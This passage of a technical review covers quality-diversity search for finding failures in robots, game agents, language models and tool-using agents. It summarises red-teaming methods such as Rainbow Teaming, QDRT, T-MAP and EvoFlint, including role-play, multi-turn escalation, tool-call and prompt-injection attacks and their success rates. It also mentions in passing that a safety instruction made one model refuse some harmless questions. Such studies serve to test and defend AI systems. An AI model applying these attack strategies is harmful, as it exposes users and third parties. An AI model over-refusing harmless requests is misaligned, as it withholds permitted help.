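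Q-DEG runs each scene four times and uses the share of failures as the score, but a scene in which all four runs fail scores zero. This rule excludes impossible scenes, but it often also excludes the solvable scenes in which the robot fails most. If the robot fails 90 per cent of the time in a scene, there is a 66 per cent chance (0.9⁴) that all four runs will fail and the scene will score zero.

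With 3,200 simulated runs each, Q-DEG and an ordinary CMA-ES search found about the same number of scenes with mixed results for two models, and Q-DEG found more for the third, π0.5. Q-DEG's scenes also looked more varied for all three models, by a measure that compares pictures of the scenes, not the failures in them. To see how severe the failures were, Zhao and colleagues set aside a fifth of the scenes from each method and measured the unmodified models' success rates on them.

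| Scenes | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.8% | 96.2% | 98.4% |
| Random changes | 29.2% | 56.3% | 77.4% |
| CMA-ES | 27.9% | 45.8% | 55.0% |
| Q-DEG | 54.8% | 47.2% | 38.0% |

Searching broadly found much milder failures than CMA-ES on π0-FAST, about equally severe ones on OpenVLA-OFT, and clearly more severe ones on π0.5. The broad search probably did worse on π0-FAST because that model breaks under small random changes, so its severe failures lie close to the standard scene and a search that spreads out moves away from them. π0.5 withstands most small changes, and the varied scenes probably served as stepping stones to failures that CMA-ES didn't reach.

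## Test teams of game-playing agents

A tester can rearrange the players on a football pitch, as Q-DEG rearranged the objects around a robot, but the outcome then depends on how two teams play. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, using Google Research Football, a simulated eleven-a-side game. They used their method, MADRID, to test TiZero, a policy that controls a team's ten outfield players.

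TiZero was a hard target. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained it for 45 days on 800 CPUs and two GPUs, mostly against earlier versions of itself. In their evaluation, it won 85 per cent of its matches and lost 6.5 per cent.

### An archive of starting positions

Each scenario starts from 42 numbers, the coordinates of the 20 outfield players and the ball. The game runs until someone scores or 128 steps have passed, about 13 seconds of a five-minute match. The search uses CMA-ME with improvement emitters. It starts from random positions and mutates a scenario by adding noise to the coordinates.

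The descriptors are the two coordinates of the ball, with the pitch divided into 160 cells. A third axis lists the 51 reference policies that TiZero is compared with, which are 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and the game's three built-in bots (easy, medium and hard). The archive therefore has 160 × 51 = 8,160 cells.

That number overstates the variety the archive can hold. A mutated scenario keeps its parent's reference policy, so the archive consists of 51 separate maps of the same pitch, one for each reference policy. If TiZero makes one mistake that every reference policy avoids, that mistake can fill 51 cells.

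### Regret without the best policy

Nobody has the best possible policy for football, so Samvelyan and colleagues estimate regret by putting a reference policy in its place:

estimated regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

V(A, B) is 1 if A scores, −1 if B scores and 0 if neither does. The opponent is TiZero in both terms, so the difference measures how much a team gains from that position by playing like the reference policy instead of like TiZero. The program averages the result over four runs.

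No reference policy can have a higher expected result than the best policy, so the expected difference is a lower bound on the true regret. But the average of four runs can exceed the true regret by luck. The archive keeps such flukes, as with the lucky roads described earlier, so its elites look worse for TiZero than they are. Fresh runs of the finished archive would show how much worse, but the paper doesn't report any.

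The estimate can also be far too low. If a reference policy makes the same mistake as TiZero, the regret is zero and the search moves elsewhere. This is a real risk because 48 of the 51 reference policies are younger versions of TiZero. A flaw that TiZero learned early and never lost would show up only in comparison with the three bots, and only if they don't share it.

### Results against two simpler searches

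Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with random sampling and with a version that kept the archive but filled it with new random scenarios instead of mutating earlier ones. Random sampling gave an average regret slightly below zero, so TiZero did slightly better than the reference policies from random positions. That comparison is unfair because random sampling had no archive in which to keep its best scenarios. The comparison with the randomly filled archive is more informative. That version kept up with MADRID early in the search and then fell behind, so mutating earlier scenarios helped, but only later in the search.

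In about 90 per cent of the scenarios MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero. The reference policies scored against TiZero about 70 per cent of the time, and most of the other runs ended without a goal. The search selected these scenarios because TiZero did badly in them, so the figures measure how much of the archive holds apparent failures, not how often TiZero fails in a match.

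Later versions of TiZero gave higher regret than earlier ones, and the bots gave about as much as versions from the middle of training. A tester who can use only a few reference policies should therefore include a strong one and at least one with a different origin. Using fewer policies would save considerable compute. Samvelyan and colleagues ran three searches for each reference policy, and each search took about 8.5 days on one GPU and ten CPUs. The searches took roughly 13,000 CPU-days in total, more than a third of what it took to train TiZero.

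Neither of the simpler searches optimised only for the highest regret, so the experiment can't show whether MADRID would have found worse failures if it hadn't had to cover the whole pitch. The worst elite reported in the paper has an estimated regret of 1.75 out of a possible 2. Each term in that estimate comes from four runs, so seven of the eight games had the worst possible result and the other had no goal.

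### Naming the mistakes

Samvelyan and colleagues watched the highest-scoring scenarios and named eleven weaknesses. Six of them are below.

| Weakness | What TiZero did | What a reference policy did |
|---|---|---|
| Offside | passed to a teammate who was clearly offside | kept the ball, ran at the goal and scored |
| Own goals | shot into its own goal | counterattacked from the same position |
| Slow-running opponents | tried to block a slow dribbler instead of tackling | walked the ball past three defenders and scored |
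| Shooting position | shot from a narrow angle | moved towards the centre before shooting |
| Passing | shot into a blocked goal | passed to a better-placed teammate |
| Hesitation | waited until the goalkeeper had the ball | shot at once |

This list is probably the most useful result of the test, but the archive didn't produce it directly. A cell records only where the ball was, so people had to find the mistakes by watching videos, and they watched only those from the top of the archive. They may have missed a twelfth kind of mistake that appeared only in a milder scenario. The paper also doesn't report how many elites show each weakness, so a developer can't tell how common own goals are in the archive.

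Some of the eleven weaknesses may have the same cause. According to Samvelyan and colleagues, TiZero always sprints. This would explain two of the weaknesses, its trouble with slow dribblers and its shooting while running. Retraining TiZero to slow down might remove both.

The regret doesn't identify the mistake either. It is 1 when the reference policy scores and TiZero, playing against itself, doesn't. It is also 1 when the reference policy's game ends without a goal and TiZero concedes one against itself. Missed chances therefore compete for the same cell as goals that the reference policy prevented. A missed chance can also have several causes. If the hard bot scores and TiZero doesn't, TiZero may attack badly from that position, or it may defend badly against a style it rarely met in training. The time limit may also be the cause, because a slow attack that would have scored after 20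 seconds counts as no goal. A tester could distinguish most of these cases by storing the regret's two terms separately and adding a descriptor for how the run ended.

TiZero seems to handle offside and passing well in familiar positions and badly in some others. This is more likely than the stronger reading by Samvelyan and colleagues, who take the offside passes as a sign that TiZero lacks a deep understanding of the rules. Lin and colleagues gave TiZero an input that marks teammates who may be offside. They also show it setting an offside trap in normal play and timing a forward's run to stay onside, although they chose those examples to illustrate its skill. They counted 19.2 passes per match for TiZero and 11.5 for the hard bot, so TiZero doesn't generally avoid passing.

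It is unclear whether the other positions ever occur in real play. The search began by placing 20 players on the pitch independently, whereas real teams keep some kind of formation, and TiZero's training penalised teammates for bunching together. Unusual positions can't fully explain TiZero's failures, because it did slightly better than the reference policies from random positions. But the search then selected the particular arrangements in which it plays badly. A tester could record positions from real matches and check how far each elite is from the nearest recorded position, or start the search from the recorded positions and limit how far each player may move.

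### Evolving both sides

MADRID depends on a supply of other policies, which it uses both as the standard for judging TiZero and as TiZero's only opponents apart from itself. The choice of opponent matters as much as the position. Samvelyan's thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), gives an invented example with three opponents and four environments. Pairing the environment and the opponent that each have the highest average regret gives a regret of 0.4, but a different pair gives 0.6. A search that picks the environment and opponent separately would miss the higher-regret pair.

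A tester without a collection of opponents can evolve one. Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, present an algorithm, GAME for short, that evolves both sides of a contest in turn. No system under test stays fixed throughout, and a solution's score is how well it does against one particular opponent. With sides called Red and Blue, the algorithm works as follows:

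1. Draw a set of random Blue solutions as opponents.
2. Give each opponent its own archive, and use a form of MAP-Elites to fill the archives with Red solutions that do well against it.
3. Pool the Red elites, group them by behaviour, and pick one elite from each group.
4. Make these the fixed opponents, and evolve Blue against them in the same way. Start Blue's archives with the results of games between the old Blue opponents and the new Red ones.
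5. Keep swapping sides until the budget runs out.

The separate archives are necessary because a solution's score depends on the strength of its opponent. In a shared archive, a solution that easily beats a weak opponent would replace one that narrowly beats a strong opponent.

For two of their three games, Anne and colleagues took the descriptors from video. An image model turns several frames of each contest into a long list of numbers (2,560 in a battle game). Each archive has a fixed number of cells whose centres move, rather than a grid. If a new solution is further from every centre than the two closest centres are from each other, it replaces one of those two. The cells are hard to interpret, as with other learned descriptors.

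In the battle game, each side had 160 units that all followed the same evolved rules. One of three runs of the main version developed something like an arms race. The share of Red elites that attacked the weakest archer rose from 0 to 40 per cent, while the share of Blue elites that healed archers rose from 1 to 30 per cent. The other two runs showed nothing similar. A narrower version, which kept one solution per opponent instead of 25, produced top strategies that were not significantly weaker, but its results varied more from run to run. This version still had 100 opponents at a time, so it was not really a search for a single best strategy.

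In the other two games, GAME was compared with a search that evolved one side against fixed opponents. In one game, soft robots wrestled, each trying to stay closest to the centre of an arena. The other was deck-building for the card game Hearthstone, with ten comparisons between decks.

| | Wrestling robots | Hearthstone decks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed opponents in the one-sided search | random robots | one starting deck |
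| Coverage, one-sided search | 42.5% | 62–72% |
| Coverage, GAME | 38.8% | 27–38% |
| Best solutions in a tournament | GAME's stronger | GAME's stronger in 7 of 10 comparisons, no clear difference in 3 |

The one-sided search found more variety but weaker competitors. In wrestling, a robot that already reaches the centre before a slow opponent gains nothing by becoming faster, so the search did not select for speed. Much of the coverage gap in Hearthstone comes from the set-up, because GAME divided 1,000 cells among 50 opponents while the one-sided search used all 1,000 for one opponent.

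### Using evolved opponents in a test

None of these experiments tested a trained policy, but the Hearthstone comparison comes close because the starting deck stayed fixed, like a system under test. Against that deck, the one-sided search found a more decisive winner than coevolution did in seven of ten cases, though the difference was never more than 1.5 points of life out of 30. It also filled about twice as many cells. A tester who wants to know what beats one finished agent is therefore better off searching against that agent directly. Coevolution is more useful for building a varied set of capable opponents to test this agent and later ones.

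In a symmetrical game, such opponents can also stand in for the missing reference policy, because an agent that copied its opponent's strategy would break even on average. An agent that loses by an average of 0.4 points therefore has an expected regret of at least 0.4 against that opponent. This argument fails for MADRID's scenarios, where one team may start in front of an open goal, unless the two sides also swap places and the tester averages the results.

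Judging the opponents themselves is harder, because strategy A may beat B and B beat C while C beats A. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) therefore calls ratings from a limited pool of opponents inherently unreliable. The usual measures of an archive also become misleading when both sides evolve. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) points out that the highest score on one side may only mean that the other side's solution was the worst available, and that high coverage may come from the variety of one side alone. It proposes choosing GAME's opponents by their tournament results instead of by behaviour and score within the archive.

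Each run of the battle experiment used two million games. A fast simulator on a GPU can handle that many, but at a minute per game on one machine, a run would take almost four years.

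## Red-team language models and the agents built on them

A search can vary a football scenario by adding noise to the players' coordinates, but randomly changing the letters of a prompt mostly produces nonsense. So when the system under test is a language model, the search uses a second language model to rewrite the prompts, as Q-DIG does with instructions for robots.

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Here, a scenario is a prompt and the answer it produces. The usual failure is a harmful answer from a model trained to refuse harmful requests. Prompts have no obvious numerical descriptor like the radius of a bend, so most testers take their descriptors from lists of categories, such as the type of harm and the style of the request. A judge model compares or scores the answers.

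### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, adapted MADRID, the football search, to prompts. They describe their method as the first to use quality-diversity search for attacks on language models. Its archive has 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories (such as fraud, self-harm and terrorism) and ten attack styles (such as slang, role play and misspellings). Each round has six steps:

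1. Pick a prompt from the archive at random, each with equal probability.
2. Choose a cell for the new prompt, favouring cells with low failure scores.
3. Have the mutator, a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, rewrite the prompt twice, first to fit the new risk category and then to fit the new style.
4. Discard the new prompt if its wording is too close to its parent's. This removed about 24 per cent of them.
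5. Send the new prompt to the system under test and record the answer.
6. Show the judge, also a Llama 2 model, this answer and the one that the cell's current prompt produced. Keep the prompt whose answer the judge considers more harmful.

Unlike plain MAP-Elites, the program chooses the cell before it runs the candidate, so it needs no classifier, and the mutator can't skip categories that are hard to write for. The program also targets cells that don't yet hold a failure. But it doesn't check whether a prompt stored under "slang" contains any slang.

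The judge compares answers instead of grading them, partly because language models agree with people more often when they compare two answers than when they grade one. A grade also has a maximum, so the search can't rank two prompts that both reach it. Because the order of the answers can bias judge models, the program asks several times, swaps the order and takes a majority vote.

Samvelyan and colleagues tested this choice by replacing the comparison with a score from Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe text. The scored version had a higher success rate as judged by Llama Guard but a lower one as judged by GPT-4. It also soon reached the maximum score, after which its archive hardly changed. They conclude that the search was exploiting Llama Guard's errors.

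After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 classified about 92 per cent of the archive as successful attacks for the smaller Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and 98 per cent for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. All four models date from 2023 or 2024. Papers in this field call this share the attack success rate. It equals failure coverage when every cell is full, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary harmful request succeeds. The rate also depends on how the developer sets up the model. A standing instruction stressing safety cut it from 92 to 51 per cent on Llama 2, but the model then also refused some harmless questions. According to Samvelyan, Rainbow Teaming has helped evaluate and improve the safety of Llama 3.

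Reusing earlier prompts helped. The full method found more failures than a version that wrote every prompt from scratch, and more than one that rewrote prompts only within their own cells. In a separate test, the search looked for trivia questions that a small Llama 2 model got wrong and a larger one answered better. The larger model's answers showed that better ones were possible, much as the reference policies did in football. The full method filled 97 per cent of that archive, compared with 90 per cent for the version that started from scratch.

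Removing the fourth step, which discards near-copies, raised the success rate from 92 to 99 per cent but made the prompts much more alike. A standard measure of shared wording rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search had reused its most effective prompts in many cells. A tester who looked only at failure coverage would have chosen this less varied archive.

A run takes 14,000 batches of model calls and about two days on a cluster. *RainbowPlus* (2025) criticises the method for using so much compute on pairwise comparisons and for keeping only one prompt per cell.

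### Training specialised attackers

Rainbow Teaming uses its mutator without further training. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces QDRT, a method that trains four copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, as attackers. The grid has 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 risk categories and 11 styles. Each attacker specialises in a few styles across all the risk categories.

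During training, the program asks an attacker for a prompt that fits a particular cell, sends the prompt to the system under test and calculates the reward

r = P(category) × P(style) × P(unsafe)

from the probabilities that judge models give. Suppose an answer is 90 per cent likely to be unsafe and 80 per cent likely to belong to the requested risk category, but the prompt is only 50 per cent likely to have the requested style. The reward is then 0.36. An attacker therefore earns less for a harmful answer that belongs in another cell, which is a check that Rainbow Teaming lacks. Every 400 steps, the program reassigns the styles so that each attacker gets those it produces most often. The archive keeps many prompts per cell, and the attackers also train on these.

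The table gives QD-score, out of a possible 154, and coverage.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1 (40%) | 53.2 (66%) | 60.0 (46%) |
| REINFORCE | 64.2 (58%) | 63.9 (58%) | 81.2 (68%) |
| GFlowNets | 80.2 (74%) | 77.0 (75%) | 101.3 (80%) |
| QDRT | 102.2 (96%) | 93.9 (98%) | 130.2 (98%) |

A rival approach trains an attacker without a grid, using REINFORCE or GFlowNets. REINFORCE is a basic form of reinforcement learning. Here it rewards the attacker only for drawing out harmful answers, so the attacker tends to settle on one kind of prompt. Hong and colleagues (2024) add a reward for prompts unlike earlier ones. Lee and colleagues (2025) applied GFlowNets to red-teaming, training the attacker to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. A prompt with a reward of 0.3 should still appear a third as often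 as one with a reward of 0.9. Wang and colleagues object that prompts can differ in wording or meaning and still share a risk category and a style. But these methods need no list of categories, so they could find a kind of failure that nobody had listed. Grid coverage can't measure that advantage, and the measure favours QDRT, which trained on the same grid.

QDRT's lead over GFlowNets comes mostly from filling more cells. The average score per filled cell (QD-score divided by the number of filled cells) is about 0.69 for QDRT and 0.70 for GFlowNets on Llama 3.1, 0.62 and 0.67 on Gemma 2, and 0.86 and 0.82 on Qwen 2.5. QDRT's averages on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 may be lower because the extra cells it fills are more difficult, so they don't prove that it searched less thoroughly.

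The comparison with Rainbow Teaming is less fair because QDRT's attackers learned from prompts that another attack program had already improved, while Rainbow Teaming started from the raw ones. Still, when judge models sorted the finished prompts into cells in this experiment, Rainbow Teaming filled at most two thirds of the grid, so some of its prompts probably didn't have the style or cause the harm that the search had asked for.

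Wang and colleagues also relabeled the styles with a judge model that had not been used in training, and QDRT kept its lead on all three models. But they kept the original harmfulness scores, which came from Llama Guard 3, the same model that had supplied the training reward. The check therefore covers errors in the style labels but not in the harmfulness scores.

### Evolving strategies instead of wording

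*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) evolves short descriptions of attacks, which a program turns into prompts. Each description names a strategy, an optional second strategy, an encoding (a way of disguising the text) and a persona. Mutations replace one named part with another, so every entry in the archive has a readable label. With an archive of prompts alone, someone has to read them to work out what they have in common.

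The grid had six strategies, six encodings and six ranges of prompt length, or 216 cells, and the search filled 36 of them across four models. It ran at most 900 prompts per model. Since there are only 36 combinations of strategy and encoding, a tester with 900 prompts could have tried each combination 25 times without any search. A search becomes more useful when the description has more parts or the harmful request also varies, but here every prompt contained the same vague placeholder.

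A program scored the answers by looking for typical refusal phrases. In a sample of 50 answers, it misclassified about 12 per cent. It gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers an intermediate score of 0.4 for every strategy, because they neither clearly refused nor complied. The search could not rank strategies that all scored the same, so a larger budget or a finer score might have given a different result.

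### Comparing generations of a model

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) applies the same idea to four generations of Google's Gemma models. Its grid uses type of harm instead of prompt length, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model judges the answers. Mitra ran three searches per model, each with 10,000 prompts. The table gives average percentages.

| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
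|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive entries with a harmful answer | 21.3 | 19.0 | 33.7 | 12.3 |
| Archive entries without a refusal | 59.4 | 45.5 | 68.7 | 33.9 |
| Harmful answers to unmodified requests | 5.2 | 5.2 | 11.3 | 4.6 |

The first version of the paper counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. Many of those answers were harmless, and counting only the harmful ones cut every success rate by more than half. Success rates from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both define success the same way.

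Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every search, so safety didn't improve steadily from one generation to the next. But with only three searches per model, this kind of statistical test can't give a p-value below 0.10, and Mitra doesn't claim the results are significant. The models also differ in size, and only Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 accept images, so the study can't show what caused the difference.

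Mitra credits evolution with adding 8 to 22 percentage points to the success rate on unmodified requests. Part of that gain comes from selection alone. The 10,000 prompts gave each of the 288 cells about 35 candidates on average, and the archive kept the best one, whereas each unmodified request had one try. The study didn't include a random search with the same number of prompts, which would have shown how much the evolution added.

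The grid shows changes that the overall rate hides. From Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, the success rate for cybercrime fell from 83 to 2 per cent, while for misinformation it fell only from 80 to 53. But a single search can be misleading. For copyright, the three searches on Gemma 4 gave rates of 3, 69 and 3 per cent, so a tester who ran only one would probably have missed the weakness.

Mitra then replayed each archive on the other generations, and only 1.4 to 7.9 per cent of the prompts produced a harmful answer. Old attacks are therefore a poor test of a new model, so testers should repeat the search for each release.

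### Following an agent's tool calls

An agent that can send email or run code may do harm without writing a harmful sentence. It may also agree to a harmful request and then fail to carry it out. *T-MAP* (2026) therefore scores the whole run, including every tool call and its result. A judge assigns each run one of four levels: the agent refuses, its tool calls fail, it completes part of the harmful task, or it completes all of it.

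Each cell in the archive pairs one of eight risk categories with one of eight attack styles. In each round, the program picks a successful prompt as the parent and a random cell as the target. An analyst model explains why the parent's run succeeded and why the run in the target cell fell short. The program also keeps a graph of tool calls, which records how often each tool worked when the agent used it directly after another, and the reasons for any failures. The mutator uses the analyst's explanations and the graph to write a new prompt. If the new run reaches the same level as the one already in the target cell, the judge compares the two directly.

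The main test used an agent based on GPT-5-mini in five environments: code execution, Slack, Gmail, a web browser and a file system. Each method except the first had 300 prompts per environment, which is fewer than five per cell. The figures are averages over the environments.

| Method | Refused | Harmful task completed | Different successful tool sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt per cell | 87.8% | 1.9% | 1.2 |
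| Repeated independent prompts | 63.1% | 10.0% | 6.0 |
| Refining each cell separately | 50.3% | 15.6% | 9.2 |
| Evolution modelled on Rainbow Teaming | 23.1% | 32.5% | 12.8 |
| T-MAP | 12.5% | 57.8% | 21.8 |

Removing the graph lowered T-MAP's completion rate by about 13 percentage points and nearly doubled the share of runs that ended in tool errors. Removing the analyst's explanations lowered the completion rate by about 9 points.

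The last column matters because, as *T-MAP* warns, an attacker could fill the archive by requesting the same sequence of tool calls in many styles. This happened to some extent. A completion rate of 57.8 per cent means about 37 of the 64 cells, but T-MAP's search found only about 22 different successful sequences in all its runs, so at least 15 of those cells must repeat a sequence from another cell. The version modelled on Rainbow Teaming filled about 21 cells with 13 sequences, nearly the same ratio. T-MAP's greater variety therefore probably comes from finding more failures, as MAP-Elites' did on Lunar Lander.

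Tool sequences are an imperfect measure too, because runs with the same sequence may send very different messages, and different sequences may have the same effect. All the runs took place in isolated test environments, without the permission checks and user confirmations that a deployed agent would usually face.

### Planning whole conversations

The searches described so far evaluate the answer to a single prompt, or the actions that follow from it. Some models refuse a harmful request when it comes first but comply when a conversation leads up to it gradually. *EvoFlint* (Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) searches for such conversations by evolving plans. A plan is a series of phases, each with a goal and a number of turns. An attacker model improvises the wording. Mutations can change, add, remove or reorder phases.

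The program scores each plan on the share of its conversations that ended in a violation and on how harmful its most harmful answer was at any turn, then ranks plans by Pareto dominance. The second score lets the program rank even plans that never succeeded. For example, a plan that gets a partly harmful answer at turn four before the model refuses ranks above one that gets only refusals.

The archive has a fixed cell for each of six risk categories but no list of styles. Inside each cell, the program uses novelty search with local competition and keeps up to 15 plans. It measures the distance between plans by converting their written descriptions into lists of numbers, called embeddings. The archive can therefore hold styles that nobody named in advance. But the distance depends only on the descriptions, so two plans can count as different even if they lead to nearly the same conversation.

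The test used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests for which EvoFlint and X-Teaming, the strongest of six rival methods, each got a harmful answer.

| System under test | X-Teaming | EvoFlint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.3 | 98.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.4 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.1 | 94.3 |
| Mean | 44.0 | 72.1 |

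EvoFlint leads by an average of more than 28 points. The paper claims that margin on every model, but the lead is about 16 points on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 18 on Qwen3-32B. X-Teaming had completed only 94 of the 159 requests on Claude Sonnet 4.6 before the cutoff. Each system ran with its published settings, so the comparison doesn't hold the number of conversations constant. EvoFlint's settings allow 1,350 conversations for the search, with 15 new plans per category in each of five generations and three conversations per plan.

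A further problem is that GPT-4o judged every answer, both to guide EvoFlint's search and to determine the final success rates. For one row of the table, it judged its own answers. Qiao and colleagues cite 84.5 per cent agreement between this judging method and HarmBench's classifier, but they didn't repeat the comparison with another judge.

As with Gemma, the results by category are more useful to a developer than the mean. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the success rate was 91 per cent for cybercrime and zero for chemical and biological harm, though the zero means only that this search found no successful attacks in five generations.

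### Failures that have no cell

A search with fixed categories looks only for the kinds of failure on its list. QDRT's risk categories include privacy, defamation, elections and intellectual property, none of which is among Rainbow Teaming's ten. Rainbow Teaming therefore has no cell for a model that readily gives away personal information, and its archive could look complete without that failure. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that future versions discover their categories automatically.

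Llama Guard, one of the two measures, makes the problem worse because it counts an unsafe answer as a successful attack only if the answer violates the cell's own risk category. If a prompt meant to elicit fraud produces a violent answer, the model under test passes, whereas GPT-4, the other measure, would count the answer as a success for the attack. A tester can recover some of the missed cases by storing every harmful answer, whatever cell the prompt was meant for, and reading those that fit no category.

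Attack styles have the same weakness as Q-DIG's styles of wording, because they describe the request rather than what went wrong in the model. A single repair might therefore fix the failures in several columns of the grid. The near-copies in Rainbow Teaming's unfiltered archive and the repeated tool sequences in T-MAP's archive suggest that this happens often enough to matter.

### Errors that the search selects

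Even a judge that is rarely wrong can fill an archive with failures that don't exist, because the search keeps prompts whose safe answers the judge wrongly calls harmful. Suppose the system under test handles every prompt in a cell safely, but the judge calls 2 per cent of the answers harmful. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false failure among 35 candidates is 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51 per cent. With 300 candidates it is over 99 per cent. Flukes on unreliable roads enter an archive in the same way, but running the prompt again may not expose a judge's error, because the judge may misjudge the new answer too.

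Second opinions on finished attacks have often been less favourable than the first:

| Attacks | First count | Second count |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming, cybersecurity prompts | automated classifier: 100% successful | human experts: 80–94% |
| Rainbow Teaming, 100 specified harmful requests | Llama Guard: 66 successful prompts | the benchmark's classifier: 8 |
| Gemma study, selected high-scoring answers | 8-billion-parameter judge: 46 harmful | 70-billion-parameter judge: 34 of those 46 |

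In the cybersecurity test, the automated classifier had also guided the search. Neither classifier is a perfect standard, so the gap between 8 and 66 successful prompts may partly reflect a stricter definition of success.

The two judges in the Gemma study agreed on refusals 96 per cent of the time but poorly on harm. Their kappa for harm was 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It was low partly because the first judge had called 46 of the 52 sampled answers harmful, which leaves little room to agree better than chance. Agreement also varied by category, with the larger judge confirming 18 of 21 harm verdicts on cybercrime but only 5 of 10 on copyright.

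Other checks are more reassuring. Four of Rainbow Teaming's researchers labelled 100 answers from its archives. They agreed with each other 83 per cent of the time, with GPT-4 81 per cent of the time and with Llama Guard 78 per cent. In T-MAP, the judge's levels correlated at 0.83 with those of human annotators over 96 runs. However, the T-MAP sample was spread evenly over all four levels, so it mainly shows that the judge can distinguish a refusal from a completed attack. It shows less about how many of the supposed completions are false, which determines the success rate.

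A tester should therefore have a second judge, preferably from a different developer, read the whole archive after the search. An archive of 100 prompts needs only 100 more judgements. The second judge helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first judge's, so people should also read a sample of the highest-scoring answers in each category. The tester can then report how many of the supposed failures these readers confirmed.

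## Check whether the failures found are really different

An archive of confirmed failures may contain the same failure many times. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) gives the example of failing scenes that differ only by a slight rotation of a piece of luggage.

### Invalid and duplicate failures

Invalid entries should be removed first, because they inflate most measures of variety. A garbled prompt resembles nothing else in the archive, so it raises the average distance between prompts. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) therefore counts only attacks of at least 20 and fewer than 1,500 characters that don't open with a stock refusal. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, which presents a tool named STELLAR-D, excludes empty requests and, in its navigation tests, failures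 on requests for places that don't exist.

Counting duplicate failures can reverse a comparison between search methods. *DreamTest* (2026) tests agents trained by reinforcement learning, using a model that predicts how a run will unfold. One of its searches mutated recorded failures of a simulated DonkeyCar, a small car that steers from camera images. On average, 36.8 tests in a batch of 50 failed, but 33.0 of those were exact copies of recorded failures. The other 3.8 fell into about 1.1 groups of similar behaviour. A search that used the same model to rank new random scenarios found 12.2 new failures in 4.8 groups. If duplicates were counted, the first search would have looked about three times as productive as the second.

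Removing exact copies isn't enough. *DreamTest* treats two scenarios as the same only if every parameter agrees to four decimal places, so a failing scenario with one parameter changed slightly can count as a new failure. STELLAR-D uses a looser rule for prompts. It embeds each one and removes prompts whose cosine similarity to another exceeds 0.8.

A failure recorded during training may also no longer occur in the finished agent. *DreamTest* used records from the agents' training, then reran most of the scenarios with the finished agents. Only 2 to 10 per cent of the verdicts changed, but most of the original verdicts were passes. Among the recorded failures, about 60 per cent in the parking and humanoid tasks and 38 per cent in the DonkeyCar task now passed. A tester who takes failures from a training log should therefore rerun all of them with the finished agent.

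### How far apart the failures are

Counting failing cells doesn't show whether they are neighbours or lie at opposite ends of the map. Zohdinasab and colleagues therefore add a measure they call misbehaviour sparseness. For n failing cells, it is

MS = (1/n) × (sum, over all failing cells, of the distance to the farthest failing cell)

The distance is the Manhattan distance, the number of steps along rows and columns. Replacing "farthest" with "nearest" gives the mean distance to the nearest neighbour. The Lunar Lander study described earlier used a version of this measure with three neighbours.

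The two measures can disagree. Suppose two searches produce archives A and B, each with four failing cells on a 10 by 10 grid. Archive A has failures at (1,1), (1,2), (10,9) and (10,10), which form two pairs in opposite corners. Archive B has one in the middle of each quarter of the grid, at (3,3), (3,8), (8,3) and (8,8).

| | Archive A | Archive B |
|---|---|---|
| Failing cells | 4 | 4 |
| Misbehaviour sparseness | 17.5 | 10 |
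| Mean distance to nearest neighbour | 1 | 5 |
| Mean distance over all pairs | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| Failing cells on a 5 by 5 grid | 2 | 4 |

Sparseness ranks A higher, although A may contain only two failures, each found twice. The mean over all pairs has the same weakness, and so does the standard deviation, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues point out in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021). Nearest-neighbour distance ranks B higher, but it can fall when a search finds more failures. If B gains a fifth failure at (3,4), its mean nearest-neighbour distance drops from 5 to 3.2, although the archive has lost no failures. A tester should therefore report nearest-neighbour distance next to the number of failing cells, and repeat the count on a coarser grid.

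Sparseness also depends little on how many failures there are. On the map of lateral position and number of turns, DeepHyperion found about 40 times as many failures as DeepJanus, but the sparseness of the two sets didn't differ significantly (p = 0.06).

### Categories and wording

Attacks on language models usually have categories instead of coordinates. *ASPIRE* (2026) presents a search for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. It sorts the confirmed failures by their consequence, by the method of injection and by where the instruction was hidden. If p₁ to p_K are the shares of failures in K categories, then

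Gini-Simpson index = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²)

normalised entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_K log p_K) / log K

The first is the chance that two failures drawn at random belong to different categories. The second is 1 when all categories have equal shares and 0 when one category has everything. Here are three ways to distribute 100 failures over ten categories:

| Distribution | Categories with a failure | Gini-Simpson | Normalised entropy |
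|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in each | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
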